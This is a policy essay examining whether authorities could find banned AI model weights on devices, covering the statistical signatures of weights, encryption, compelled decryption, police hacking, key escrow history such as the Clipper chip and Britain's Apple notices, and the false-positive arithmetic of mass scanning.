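Unencrypted weights have a recognisable statistical pattern, even in a file without its header. Many models store each parameter in a 16-bit format called BF16. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent (the number's rough size as a power of two), and seven give the finer detail. Most of a model's parameters are close to zero and broadly similar in size, so the same few exponents recur.

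Engineers have studied this pattern because it lets them shrink models without losing information. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, measured it with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the share of parameters that have the exponent x. This gives the average number of bits needed to record an exponent, which would be 8 if all 256 possible exponents were equally common. In the language models they tested, it was about 2.6, and only around 40 of the exponents occurred. The other eight bits were close to random, so each 16-bit parameter carried roughly 10.6 bits of information. Zhang and colleagues cut a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 from 812 gigabytes to 551 by recording the exponents more efficiently, without changing the model's outputs.

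The pattern is widespread. *ZipServ* (2026) found that the seven most common exponents covered more than 95 per cent of the weights in leading open models, and *To Compress or Not* (2025) found similarly low entropy in image generators. In a BF16 file, every second byte contains the sign and most of the exponent, so a scanner could detect the pattern by reading a few kilobytes.

This would not prove that the file was a model, because a file of laboratory measurements could look much the same. *LCT* (2026) calculates that random numbers drawn from a bell curve have an exponent entropy of 2.545 bits when stored in the same format, almost the same as real weights. The pattern also fades when people compress models. In *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components*, Heilper and Singer (2025) still found it in 8-bit weights, but the values in the two 4-bit formats they tested looked almost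 uniformly random. Only the scaling factors, which restore the values to their proper size, kept much structure. For the heavily compressed models that people run at home, the file's header would be more useful to a scanner than this pattern.

Encryption hides the header and the pattern. A good cipher's output looks random whatever the input, so encrypting the same model with two different passwords produces two files with nothing recognisable in common. Neither hashing nor approximate matching can connect either file to the original. A scanner can detect only a large unreadable file, which could equally be a phone backup, a photographer's archive or a disk image (a copy of an entire drive).

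Even detecting that a file is encrypted can be difficult. Compression, like encryption, makes data look random, and photos, videos and office documents are usually compressed. De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues (2020) note in *EnCoD* that this misleads detectors that rely on entropy. They trained a classifier, also called EnCoD, to distinguish compressed data from encrypted data. In *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data* (2021), it was right 86 per cent of the time on 512-byte fragments, and did better on larger fragments of some common file types. Even a perfect classifier would show only that a file was encrypted. The file's size is a weak clue to its contents, because an archive may hold many files.

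### What the AI discoveries of 2026 changed

A scanner could read encrypted disks and archives if somebody broke the cipher. In 2026, AI systems found new attacks on several kinds of cryptography, but none of those attacks is known to open an encrypted disk or archive.

Encrypted disks and archives mostly use the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a symmetric cipher, which encrypts and decrypts data with the same key. Public-key systems, such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, use a pair of keys. They let a browser and a website agree on a secret over an open network, or a computer check that a software update is genuine.

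In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on a weakened form of AES. Standard AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works against seven. Anthropic said the attack did not break the full cipher. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack of its kind, but the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of data the attacker has chosen, enough to fill more than 600 billion billion one-terabyte drives. Police with a seized disk also could not choose what its owner had encrypted.

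The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains why public-key systems are more exposed than symmetric ciphers. Public-key systems need a mathematical problem that is easy to compute in one direction but hard to reverse without the key. Few known problems qualify, and those that do have a neat structure that an AI system can exploit. Symmetric ciphers are deliberately messy, and although Green does not rule out real progress against them, he thinks it would take entirely new techniques.

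The more serious findings emerged on 2 December, when US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not name the algorithms, but Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the accompanying guidance that the problem lay in 256-bit elliptic curves. The guidance told operators to check the algorithms they use for key establishment, signatures and certificates, all public-key tasks. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, then reported that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was broken and that other things were safe for now. He added that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet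 exploit the weakness in a working system.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's older guidance already favoured the larger curves and RSA keys that the new advisory recommends. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) named no algorithm in their joint statement of 5 December, but they said that the new post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. Those standards replace public-key systems, not AES, so the statement is consistent with Valsorda's reading but does not confirm it.

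Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that some news coverage confused these undisclosed findings with a separate result that Anthropic had published on 30 November. That result concerned lattices, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, assessed the work and remains confident in those standards. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) jokes that using the lattice result would take a quantum computer larger than the universe.

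The findings could matter more for some end-to-end encrypted storage. A service may encrypt files with AES but use elliptic curves to protect the AES keys, especially when people share folders. If an attack on those curves became practical, a provider that held both the files and the protected keys might be able to read the files, as might a thief who had copied both. A government could not easily base its search plans on this flaw while urging everyone to fix it.

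### Scanning before encryption

If the authorities can't break the encryption, they can try to scan files before the owner encrypts them, as Apple planned to do with iCloud photos. To cover archives, a device scanner would have to check each file when it arrived or when a program opened it. This would detect a listed model that someone downloaded and later encrypted, but would miss one that the owner had encrypted before the ban and never reopened, or one that reached the computer already encrypted.

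Almost everyone who lost privacy because of this scanning would be innocent. A lawyer might encrypt case notes so that no one else can read them, but the scanner would read them when the lawyer opened them. If it compared only exact hashes and reported only matches, it would reveal very little about the notes. But an attacker who took control of the scanner could read them without breaking the encryption.

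Compulsory scanning would also restrict which software people could run. Linux, a free operating system, lets its users inspect and replace any part of it, including a scanner. If a government allowed this, the people most determined to keep a model would use Linux to avoid scanning. The government could instead ban unapproved operating systems, but that would take control of their computers away from millions of programmers, researchers and hobbyists who had done nothing wrong.

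### Making a suspect hand over the password

Ordering one person to unlock one file avoids most of this. In Britain, section 49 of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets the police, usually with a judge's permission, serve a notice on someone they reasonably believe has the key. The demand must be proportionate and necessary for a purpose such as preventing or detecting crime, and there must be no other reasonably practicable way to get the information. Refusal carries up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency.

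British courts have given suspects little protection against these notices. In 2008 the Court of Appeal, in *R v S and A*, compared an encryption key to the key to a locked drawer, which exists whatever the suspect says. The court accepted that knowing the key could itself sometimes be incriminating, but it upheld the notices. Two years later a court jailed Oliver Drage, a 19-year-old, for 16 weeks because he would not give police his 50-character password. The border power that Parliament added in 2026 is quicker to use, but it covers only child sexual abuse images.

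In the United States, the Fifth Amendment protects people from being compelled to be witnesses against themselves in a criminal case, and courts disagree about whether entering a password counts. Much of the disagreement concerns the "foregone conclusion" doctrine, which comes from a 1976 Supreme Court case about tax papers. Under this doctrine, handing over documents reveals nothing new if the government already knows that they exist, that the suspect has them and that they are genuine. Some judges apply the doctrine to the password itself and ask only whether the suspect knows it. Others ask whether the government already knows what is in the files, or refuse to extend the doctrine to passwords at all.

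| Court | Year | Can a court compel the suspect? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal appeals court, 11th Circuit | 2012 | No, if the government cannot show that it knows files are there |
| Massachusetts | 2019 | Yes, if prosecutors prove beyond reasonable doubt that the suspect knows the password |
| Pennsylvania | 2019 | No |
| Indiana | 2020 | No, unless the government already knows which files it would find |
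| New Jersey | 2020 | Yes, if the suspect's knowledge of the passcode is a foregone conclusion |
| Illinois | 2023 | Yes, on similar grounds |

The 2012 case most resembles a search for hidden weights. The court refused to make the owner decrypt his drives because the government's expert conceded that they might contain nothing. Prosecutors would be in the same position if a scanner found a large unreadable file. A record that the owner had once downloaded a banned model would help prosecutors, but it would not prove that the model was in that file. The suspect in the Pennsylvania case won even though he had told officers that they both knew what was on his computer.

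The US Supreme Court declined to hear the New Jersey case in 2021, and federal appeals courts have since disagreed about fingerprint locks. In 2024 the 9th Circuit allowed police to use a man's thumb to unlock his phone, because this revealed nothing in his mind. In January 2025 the appeals court in Washington, DC held that making a suspect unlock a phone with his thumb was testimony, because it showed that he controlled the phone and knew how to open it. An American's protection can therefore depend on the state, the court and the kind of lock.

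Compelled decryption takes almost no privacy from people under no suspicion, provided the authorities must first have evidence about a particular person. It does put innocent suspects at risk, especially those who have forgotten a password. Under the British Act, once prosecutors show that someone had the key in the past, the court presumes they still have it. If the accused produces enough evidence to put this in doubt, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that they still have the key. In the United States, Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police sergeant who said he could not remember his passwords, spent more than four years in jail for contempt before an appeals court ordered his release in 2020.

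The power is also weakest against the people Bostrom worries about, because someone planning mass murder is unlikely to give up a password to avoid two or even five years in prison.

### Police hacking

Officers who can't get the password from the suspect may be able to get it from the suspect's computer. With a warrant, they can exploit a flaw in its software, install a monitoring program and wait for the owner to type the password or open the file. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 regulates this method in Britain under the name equipment interference. It can work before the suspect knows about the investigation, but it can't reach a disconnected drive unless the owner plugs the drive in.

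Police can also hack many people at once. In 2020 French police put malicious software on phones that used EncroChat, an encrypted service popular with criminals, and collected messages without first building a case against each user. Europol had counted more than 6,500 resulting arrests by June 2023. Those arrests are a strong argument for hacking a service that criminals favour, but a similar operation against everyone who used a popular archive program would mostly reach people with ordinary reasons to encrypt their files.

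The greater harm to everyone else comes from the flaws themselves. Police who want to keep using a flaw have a reason not to tell the company that could fix it, and criminals may find it too. The US National Security Agency kept one Windows flaw secret for its own operations until its tool for exploiting the flaw leaked. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware used that tool to spread around the world and disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

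AI could make hacking easier. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit flaws in almost all the software the company tested it on, including several major cryptographic libraries. Those flaws were programming errors, which can let an attacker bypass a mathematically sound cipher. Developers can use the same models to find and fix such errors, so the police may get more ways into a device but be able to use each one for less time.

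Officers who have the drive can also try to guess its password without weakening anyone else's security. At 10,000 guesses a second, trying every combination of eight lowercase letters would take about eight months. Ten letters would take nearly 450 years. Guessing works mainly against people who choose short or predictable passwords.

### Treating large encrypted files as suspicious

A government could require scanners to report any large file they can't read. This would be technically simple, but it would make a lawful security measure a reason for investigation. Suppose there are 50 million devices, of which one in 10,000 holds a prohibited model and one in 20 holds a large encrypted file. The scanners would report 2.5 million devices. Even if all 5,000 prohibited models were in encrypted files, 499 of every 500 reports would concern a device without a prohibited model.

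Raising the size limit would reduce the number of reports, but it would also let smaller models through. A limit of 200 gigabytes might catch an encrypted copy of Beam but would miss a 2-gigabyte model. A limit low enough to catch the smaller model would also flag many ordinary backups.

A scanner that reported files for being encrypted would report many people who had followed official advice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lists encryption as one way to keep personal data secure, and Britain kept that provision when it left the EU. The scanner would therefore report a clinic for encrypting its patient records, which data-protection law encourages. The clinic would have to open the records for an investigator to clear itself. Otherwise, people would learn to avoid reports by leaving such files unencrypted, where thieves could read them too.

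## Key escrow and what it would add

A government could also deal with encrypted files through key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of people's decryption keys and the authorities can obtain one when the law allows. The United States tried to introduce this for telephone calls in the 1990s, and most of the arguments about it date from that attempt.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the American telephone company AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls on an ordinary phone. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency hurriedly designed a replacement, the Clipper chip, which the government unveiled in April 1993. Matt Blaze, who was starting his career as a cryptographer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recounts these events in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011).

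Every chip had a serial number and a secret unit key. One government agency held share A of that key, and another held share B. Combining the shares gave the whole key, K = A ⊕ B, where ⊕ compares the shares bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. One share alone revealed nothing about K, so a corrupt official at one agency could not eavesdrop on anyone.

For each call, the two phones agreed on a temporary session key. Each phone also sent a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, and the other phone's chip would not decrypt the call until it received a valid one. The field held the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), a short code for checking that the field belonged to that call. A "family key" shared by all the chips encrypted the whole field. Police who tapped a call would decrypt the field with the family key,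 read the serial number and take it to the two agencies. With both shares of the unit key, they could recover the session key and listen.

Blaze found a weakness in the checksum. The receiving chip did not have the other chip's unit key, so it could not check whether the encrypted session key was genuine. It could test only the checksum, which has just 65,536 possible values. Someone could therefore feed random fields to their own chip until it accepted one, which took about 40 minutes on the card Blaze was using, and send that field with the call. The other phone would work normally, but police would recover a useless key.

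*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) set out the attack. The New York Times (1994) reported it on the front page, explaining that the flaw would let two people keep their conversation from the police but would not let an outsider read it. NIST (1994) replied that the chip had met its basic design objective and that private use was strictly voluntary. The first point was reasonable, because few callers would have bothered with Blaze's trick. But voluntary use weakened the scheme more than the flaw did, because a criminal could buy another product.

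Blaze thinks the plan would have failed even with a better checksum. The growing database of keys would have attracted thieves. Clipper also needed special hardware, and AT&T's version cost more than $1,000, while software could encrypt calls for almost nothing. AT&T was the only company to make a full product. The government's main leverage was its control over exports of strong encryption, and by the end of the decade it had relaxed those rules and given up on escrow. The hardware objection is weaker today because phones and many laptops already contain a chip that protects keys.

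### The expert reports of 1997 and 2015

Later proposals replaced Clipper's chip with software and private companies that would hold the keys. In response, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) examined what all such schemes have in common. The paper, written by 11 cryptographers and security engineers including Blaze, concluded that any system with a recovery feature is inherently less secure, more expensive and harder to use than the same system without one.

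*The Risks of Key Recovery* (1997) based part of its reasoning on scale. Officials wanted access at any hour, without users' knowledge, to products used all over the world. Thousands of organisations would have to hold keys, and thousands of police forces would request them. Staff at any key-holder could abuse their position, and someone would have to check that each request was genuine, often in a hurry. The second edition (1998) described the paper's main finding as "substantively unchallenged".

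The same 11 people and four others returned to the subject in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), after the British prime minister and the head of the FBI had again called for access to encrypted data. The paper argued that such access would do more damage than in the 1990s because much more depended on the internet by then. It also asked which governments would get access, since a phone company that had to open messages for Britain would find it hard to refuse China.

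They also objected that escrow conflicts with forward secrecy, the practice of using a fresh key for each conversation and then destroying it, so that someone who steals a key later cannot read old messages. This objection doesn't apply to stored model weights, because anyone who wants to open an encrypted file later has to keep its key.

The 1997 group also conceded that people rarely need to recover the key to a finished phone call but often need a spare key to their own files, because they could lose everything on a disk if they forget a password. Companies keep spare keys to their employees' files for the same reason. A mandate for stored files would therefore depart less from ordinary practice than Clipper did, but collecting millions of keys in one place would still be dangerous.

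### Access limited by warrant

Officials usually reply that the police want access only to particular people's data. After a tribunal ruling in November 2026, a British government spokesperson said a judge can already authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car. "The online world is no different," the spokesperson said, adding that the government never has direct access to a company's systems or data (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

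The comparison between key escrow and a house search warrant holds for who may lawfully look. It holds less well for what must be done in advance, because police can break down a door without everyone having deposited a house key. However, good encryption may be impossible to break, so a warrant that works on any house can be useless against an encrypted disk.

Levy and Robinson, who later defended device scanning, tried in 2018 to describe access that would meet the experts' objections. They suggested that a messaging company could silently add an officer to a suspect's conversation without changing the encryption. Martin reports that they expected the details of any such scheme to become public and did not think criminals would simply switch services when that happened. They were probably right about some criminals, since many people never change a default setting. However, their method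 applies to live conversations, so it would not give an officer access to a file of weights in an archive.

William Barr, then the US attorney general, made a bolder argument in 2019. He accepted that access would add some risk, but thought the choice was obvious when he compared two imaginary worlds, using numbers he had made up as an illustration. In the first, consumers have 99 per cent protection against cyber threats and the police get 80 per cent of the access they want. In the second, protection is 99.5 per cent and the police get no access. Many people would agree with him given those numbers, but critics fear rare failures that would expose millions of people at once.

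In 2018, Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed the design that best fits a promise to unlock phones only with a warrant. A phone would encrypt its passcode so that only the manufacturer could recover it. Police with a warrant and the phone would send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it inside a guarded vault. The phone would then become permanently read-only, so that nobody could tamper with the evidence or use the phone in secret.

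Nobody could use Ozzie's system to search phones remotely, which protects against mass surveillance. But the system depends on one company guarding a secret that opens an enormous number of phones while it answers requests from thousands of police forces, and on public-key encryption staying secure for as long as the phones are in use. If a manufacturer had used one of the elliptic curves that worried American agencies in December 2026, a practical attack could expose every encrypted passcode already copied from a phone.

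### When outsiders used built-in access

Between 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders listened to more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including the prime minister's. The network's Ericsson switches contained functions for lawful wiretaps, although Vodafone had not bought the software that let its staff manage them. The intruders installed a program that switched those functions on and copied the calls to prepaid phones. Vodafone discovered the program only after it interfered with the delivery of text messages.

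A 1994 law also requires American telephone companies to build in a way to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese hacking group, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had gained access to the systems that several of them used for this. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed the next month that hackers linked to the Chinese government had stolen call records, copied information about court-ordered surveillance, and intercepted some private communications, mostly those of people in government or politics. China could have learned from the surveillance information which of its agents the Americans were watching. In December, officials advised people to use encrypted messaging apps.

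Neither case involved escrow. In Greece, the intruders misused a function that copied calls the network could already access. The Chinese hackers got into the American networks largely through ordinary weaknesses in the companies' equipment, and could have stolen the call records even if no wiretap system had existed. Someone who steals escrowed keys still needs the encrypted data, so in that respect escrow is safer than a live wiretapping system.

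Key escrow is worse in another respect. Vodafone ended the eavesdropping by removing the rogue program, but a thief with a stolen key can open every copy of the data made before the theft, and no update can re-encrypt a copy the thief already has. An escrow agency would also hold a record of whose keys the police had requested, much like the record the hackers copied in America.

One stolen key can expose many people's data. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to forge the digital passes that let people into their email, and read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. Microsoft had made the key for its own use, not for the police, but most agencies that might hold escrowed keys have far less money for security than Microsoft.

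### Britain's orders to Apple

The most important current dispute is about cloud backups. By default, Apple holds the keys to most of what people store in iCloud and can decrypt it when a court or the police make a lawful request. Users who turn on Advanced Data Protection keep the keys to most of that data on their own devices, though Apple still holds the keys to mail, contacts and calendars.

In January 2025 British officials reportedly gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order requiring a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an account that describes a demand for access to the encrypted data of Apple users worldwide. In February Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new British users. Apple therefore held the keys to their data, as it always had for customers who never turned the feature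 on, and did not have to build a new way in.

American politicians objected. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review, and President Trump said the notice was like something one hears about with China. Britain reportedly withdrew it and then issued another that covered only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first challenge, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, but Apple brought a second in July 2026. In *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, Constantin (2026) describes the narrower notice as a retreat after the government lost the first round. Liberty (2026), a British civil-rights group with its own case against the notices, warns that they could expose people's bank details, health records and private conversations.

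The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national-security cases, confirmed on 19 November 2026 that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that even admitting this would harm national security. The judges disagreed, partly because they inferred that officials had authorised newspaper briefings about the notice. They did not publish the notice or decide whether it is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

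*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) sets out two of Apple's arguments. Apple questions whether the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with people's rights more than its aim requires. The government replies that Apple has helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". In late November, new users in Britain still could not turn on the security feature at issue. Apple had told existing users they would have to switch it off to keep using their iCloud accounts, but had not set a deadline.

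This arrangement resembles key escrow, with the cloud company as the escrow agent. It is riskier than Clipper in one way, because Apple holds both the keys and the encrypted files, and an intruder might find them together. It also makes it technically possible for Apple to scan the files. An order that officials defend as a way to reach terrorists' backups leaves new British customers' cloud drives readable by Apple. A later government could ask the company to check those drives for banned model weights, though nobody is known to have proposed this.

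### The European Union's plans

The EU has moved more slowly and not chosen a method. The European Commission published its *Roadmap for lawful and effective access to data for law enforcement* in June 2025. Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access* found no sign that the roadmap included a law forcing companies to break encryption. The Commission instead planned to have experts identify suitable technical tools and to help the police agency Europol acquire better decryption equipment for use after 2030.

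The European Commission's *Informal Commission Expert Group for a Technology Roadmap on Encryption* sets the terms of reference for those experts. It allows up to 15 members, including representatives of Europol, the EU's cybersecurity agency and its data-protection supervisor. Any method the group recommends must be able to target specific data and individuals, and must not undermine cybersecurity. A member of Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at (2025), reported that a colleague described the assignment as a roadmap for "a square that is also round".

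Unlike key escrow, some alternatives don't require anyone to collect the keys of people who are not under investigation. *Data Retention and Encryption Workarounds* (2026), from the European Criminal Bar Association (ECBA), describes a study by the EU's rights agency that is meant to inform the roadmap. The study covers three such alternatives, which are forensic examination of seized devices, remote access and making suspects unlock their devices. It also covers obliging service providers to cooperate.

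The Commission had aimed to finish the technology roadmap by mid-2026. On an undated web page about encryption, it describes the roadmap as still to come and says that its steps since 2018 "do not in any way prohibit, limit or weaken encryption". A scanner that searched everyone's files for prohibited weights would not meet the experts' terms of reference, because it would not target anyone in particular.

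### How often encryption blocks a wiretap

American courts publish wiretap figures that partly show how much the police need escrow. Blaze cites the report for 2010, when investigators met encryption in only 6 of 3,194 wiretaps and still got the evidence in all six. He said this was because an unencrypted copy of the data, or the key, usually exists on some computer the police can reach.

Those figures are now badly out of date because popular messaging apps have since begun to encrypt conversations by default. In the courts' report for 2020, investigators encountered encryption in about 400 of roughly 2,400 wiretaps and could decipher the messages in only about 15. Encryption defeated at least part of about one wiretap in six, a much more serious problem than Blaze described. The figures do not show how many of those investigations failed, because the police may have had other calls, witnesses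 or a seized phone.

Wiretaps also reveal little about stored files. The FBI claimed that encryption had kept it out of 7,775 devices in a single year, and its director used the number to argue for access. In 2018 the bureau admitted it had counted many devices more than once, and the Washington Post reported an internal estimate of about 1,200. Even the lower figure means a lot of locked evidence. But investigators already had all of those devices, and none of these statistics measure how often the police fail to find a person they have no reason to suspect.

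### From one suspect to everyone

Finding an unknown person who holds a banned model would require using escrowed keys far more often than opening a known suspect's disk. Checking the encrypted files on 50 million devices once a day, for example, would mean using the keys about 18 billion times a year. No judge or official could review that many requests one by one.

The protection that Clipper got from splitting each key between two agencies would mostly disappear too. Two agencies can restrain each other if each examines a request before releasing its share. If both have to answer automatically, all day and for every device, an intruder who can send convincing requests does not need to corrupt anyone. The keys would also have to stay on networked computers, where they are hardest to protect.

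Despite this exposure, escrow would find few copies that a device scanner could not. A scanner misses models that people encrypted before the ban, and escrow would miss them too, because nobody put those keys in escrow. The owners would have to hand over the keys or re-encrypt the files with an approved program, and someone hiding a banned model would do neither. Escrow would help mainly with files that approved software had encrypted before they reached the device, or with files stored on machines that had no scanner.

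Key escrow would also have to cover encryption software that anyone can download free and alter. A programmer could delete the escrow feature from an open-source program such as VeraCrypt and share the result, or write a new program, since the design of the AES cipher is public. In 2016 Schneier and two colleagues counted 865 encryption products from 55 countries, about two-thirds from outside the United States. Export controls did not stop such software from spreading abroad in the 1990s. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as books, which they could legally send abroad, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer.

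A government that wanted escrow to work would therefore also have to ban the unapproved programs, and would face the same problem it had with model weights. Copies of the programs are on people's disks, they are easy to alter, and many of their owners use them for good reasons. The programs are also much smaller than the models, so they are easier to hide.

Even perfect control over approved software would leave a gap. Someone could encrypt a model with an old program, then put the result in an archive whose key is in escrow. The archive would look compliant until the authorities opened it and found an encrypted file they could not read. Clipper's designers could at least make their chips block calls that lacked an access field, but an ordinary encryption program cannot distinguish a holiday video from hidden ciphertext.

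Escrow is more useful once the police have a suspect. Windows often saves a recovery key for the computer's disk to the owner's Microsoft account, in case the owner gets locked out. In January 2026 Forbes reported that Microsoft had given the FBI such keys for three laptops in a fraud investigation in Guam, and that it receives about 20 requests for them a year. With a similar request, the police could open a suspect's disk without arguing over whether a court can compel the suspect to reveal the password. They could read the weights only if the suspect had left the key with Microsoft and had not put the weights in a separate encrypted archive.

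## How often lawful models would be flagged

Even a scanner that could read every file, encrypted or not, would report some people who had no banned model. The number of false reports depends on how accurate the scanner is and how many devices it checks. The rarer the banned model is, the more likely false reports are to outnumber correct ones.

### The base-rate calculation

The base rate, p, is the share of scanned devices that really hold a prohibited model. The detection rate, d, is the share of those devices that the scanner reports. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of all the other devices that it reports by mistake. The share of reports that are correct is then

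pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the authorities scan a billion devices, 10,000 of which hold a prohibited model, and the scanner correctly reports 90 per cent of those, or 9,000. If its false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent, it also reports about a million devices that hold no prohibited model, so only about 0.9 per cent of its reports are correct. If its false-positive rate is one in a million, it makes about 1,000 false reports, and about 90 per cent of its reports are correct.

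| False-positive rate | Correct reports | Wrong reports | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | about 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,000 | about 10,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9,000 | about 1,000 | 90% |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows how many people would keep a banned model, but the pattern holds whenever the model is rare. Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would add 1,000 correct reports without reducing the number of wrong ones.

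The share of correct reports would also fall as the ban succeeded. If most owners deleted their copies and only 100 devices held the model, the scanner with the 0.1 per cent error rate would make 90 correct reports and still about a million wrong ones. Those 100 owners would include the determined people Bostrom worries about, so his argument for scanning would be strongest when each report was least likely to be correct.

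The same software's flags are much more likely to be correct when it scans only suspects. If police had good reason to search 1,000 people and 100 of them had the model, the scanner would find 90 of those 100 and wrongly flag about one of the other 900.

Some people would be more likely to be falsely reported than others, although the calculation assumes that mistakes fall on devices at random. If each check had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of error, a hobbyist with 50 lawful models would have about a 5 per cent chance of a false report. If the scanner mistook one popular lawful model for a banned one, it would report everybody who had that model.

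### Mistakes on the list

Exact matching almost never produces a match between two different files. SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Even if a billion devices each held a million files and the list contained a million hashes, an accidental match would be practically impossible. Lawful models would be flagged because their files had been put on the list by mistake.

A downloaded model is usually a folder containing the weights and other files, including a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. Models from the same family often use identical tokenizer files, so if officials hashed every file in a banned model's folder, the scanner would flag people who had only lawful models from that family. A similar mistake could occur if someone made a prohibited model by adding an adapter to a lawful one. If officials listed the unchanged original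 file, the scanner would flag everyone who used the lawful model.

German police have made this kind of error with web addresses. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes a notice that the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) sent to the hosting company Flokinet in 2025. The notice listed two addresses on Flokinet's servers as criminal content and urgently asked the company to remove them. One led to a video of the composer Hans Zimmer making film music and the other to a song by a Spanish opera singer. YouTube hosted both videos, and the Flokinet site that gave access to them had been offline for six months. The BKA explained that it automatically collects links from criminal platforms and asks providers to delete the content, and that the collected links can include lawful ones.

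### Lawful relatives of a banned model

Approximate matching can flag a lawful model as a banned one when both come from the same original. Suppose someone fine-tunes a popular open-weight model to help design pathogens, and the government bans the result. Other people have fine-tuned the same original for translation, medicine or fiction, and all these versions, including the banned one, still closely resemble the original.

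Compression makes a banned model harder to tell apart from lawful models fine-tuned from the same parent. Quantising a model to half a byte per parameter often changes its parameters more than fine-tuning did. A simple similarity test that is loose enough to recognise a compressed copy of the banned model will therefore match many of those lawful models too. A more careful scanner could subtract the parent's parameters and compare only the changes made by fine-tuning, but the authorities would first have to identify the parent of each banned model.

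Hugging Face listed more than a million models in September 2024 and more than two million by late 2025, many of them altered versions of a few popular originals.

Merging, which combines the parameters of several models, creates cases that software cannot settle. EvoLLM-JP, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, combines a Japanese-language model with two mathematical models. If a government banned one of the mathematical models, a scanner might correctly identify it as a parent of EvoLLM-JP. Flagging EvoLLM-JP would then be correct under the Senate's proposed rule for the Pentagon, which covers derivative models, but a mistake under a law that banned only the original.

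A model can also get its behaviour from one model and its weights from another. In January 2025 DeepSeek published several small models that it had made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on answers from its much larger R1. Their names include "DeepSeek-R1" and their answers can resemble R1's, but their weights derive from Qwen and Llama. If a government banned R1, a scanner that checked names or answers might report the small models, while one that compared weights would not.

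Unrelated models can share an architecture (the arrangement of their layers), so a match based only on file headers should lead to a closer comparison, not a report.

Errors would probably increase if a government wanted the scanner to find dangerous models that were not on any list. Abelson and colleagues describe a similar problem with text. Europol uses a list of about 5,000 words, including slang, for drugs and guns. Software that reported everyone whose messages contained enough of these words would flag law-abiding hunters, gun collectors and writers. A scanner designed to find models that can hack would likewise flag the ones that security staff use to test their own networks.

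### Models that people do not know they have

Some lawful models reach a device without its owner choosing them. In May 2026 the computer scientist Alexander Hanff reported that Google's Chrome browser was downloading a 4-gigabyte file called "weights.bin", which holds Gemini Nano, a language model that runs on the user's own computer. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* describes finding the file on a Mac, in a folder that the operating system normally hides, and confirms that Chrome never asks permission to download it.

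Google said that Gemini Nano had been available since 2024 and that Chrome removes it when a device runs short of resources (TechBriefly, 2026). Since February 2026, users have also been able to turn it off and delete it. Critics complain that Chrome downloads the model again if someone deletes only the file (AI Law Wiki, 2026). An owner who deleted an unfamiliar model's file could therefore have the model again without knowing.

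Hanff multiplied the file's size by Chrome's roughly 3.5 billion users to estimate the data involved. The estimate is an upper limit, because many of those users have devices that can't run the model.

Phone and computer makers install models too. Recent iPhones, iPads and Macs can run an Apple language model of about 3 billion parameters, and in January 2025 Apple began turning on by default the features that use it. Microsoft supplies a small language model, Phi Silica, for its Copilot+ PCs. Samsung said in January 2026 that it had put Google's Gemini features on about 400 million phones and tablets and planned to double that number during the year. Some of those features run on Google's servers, so the figure overstates how many devices store a model.

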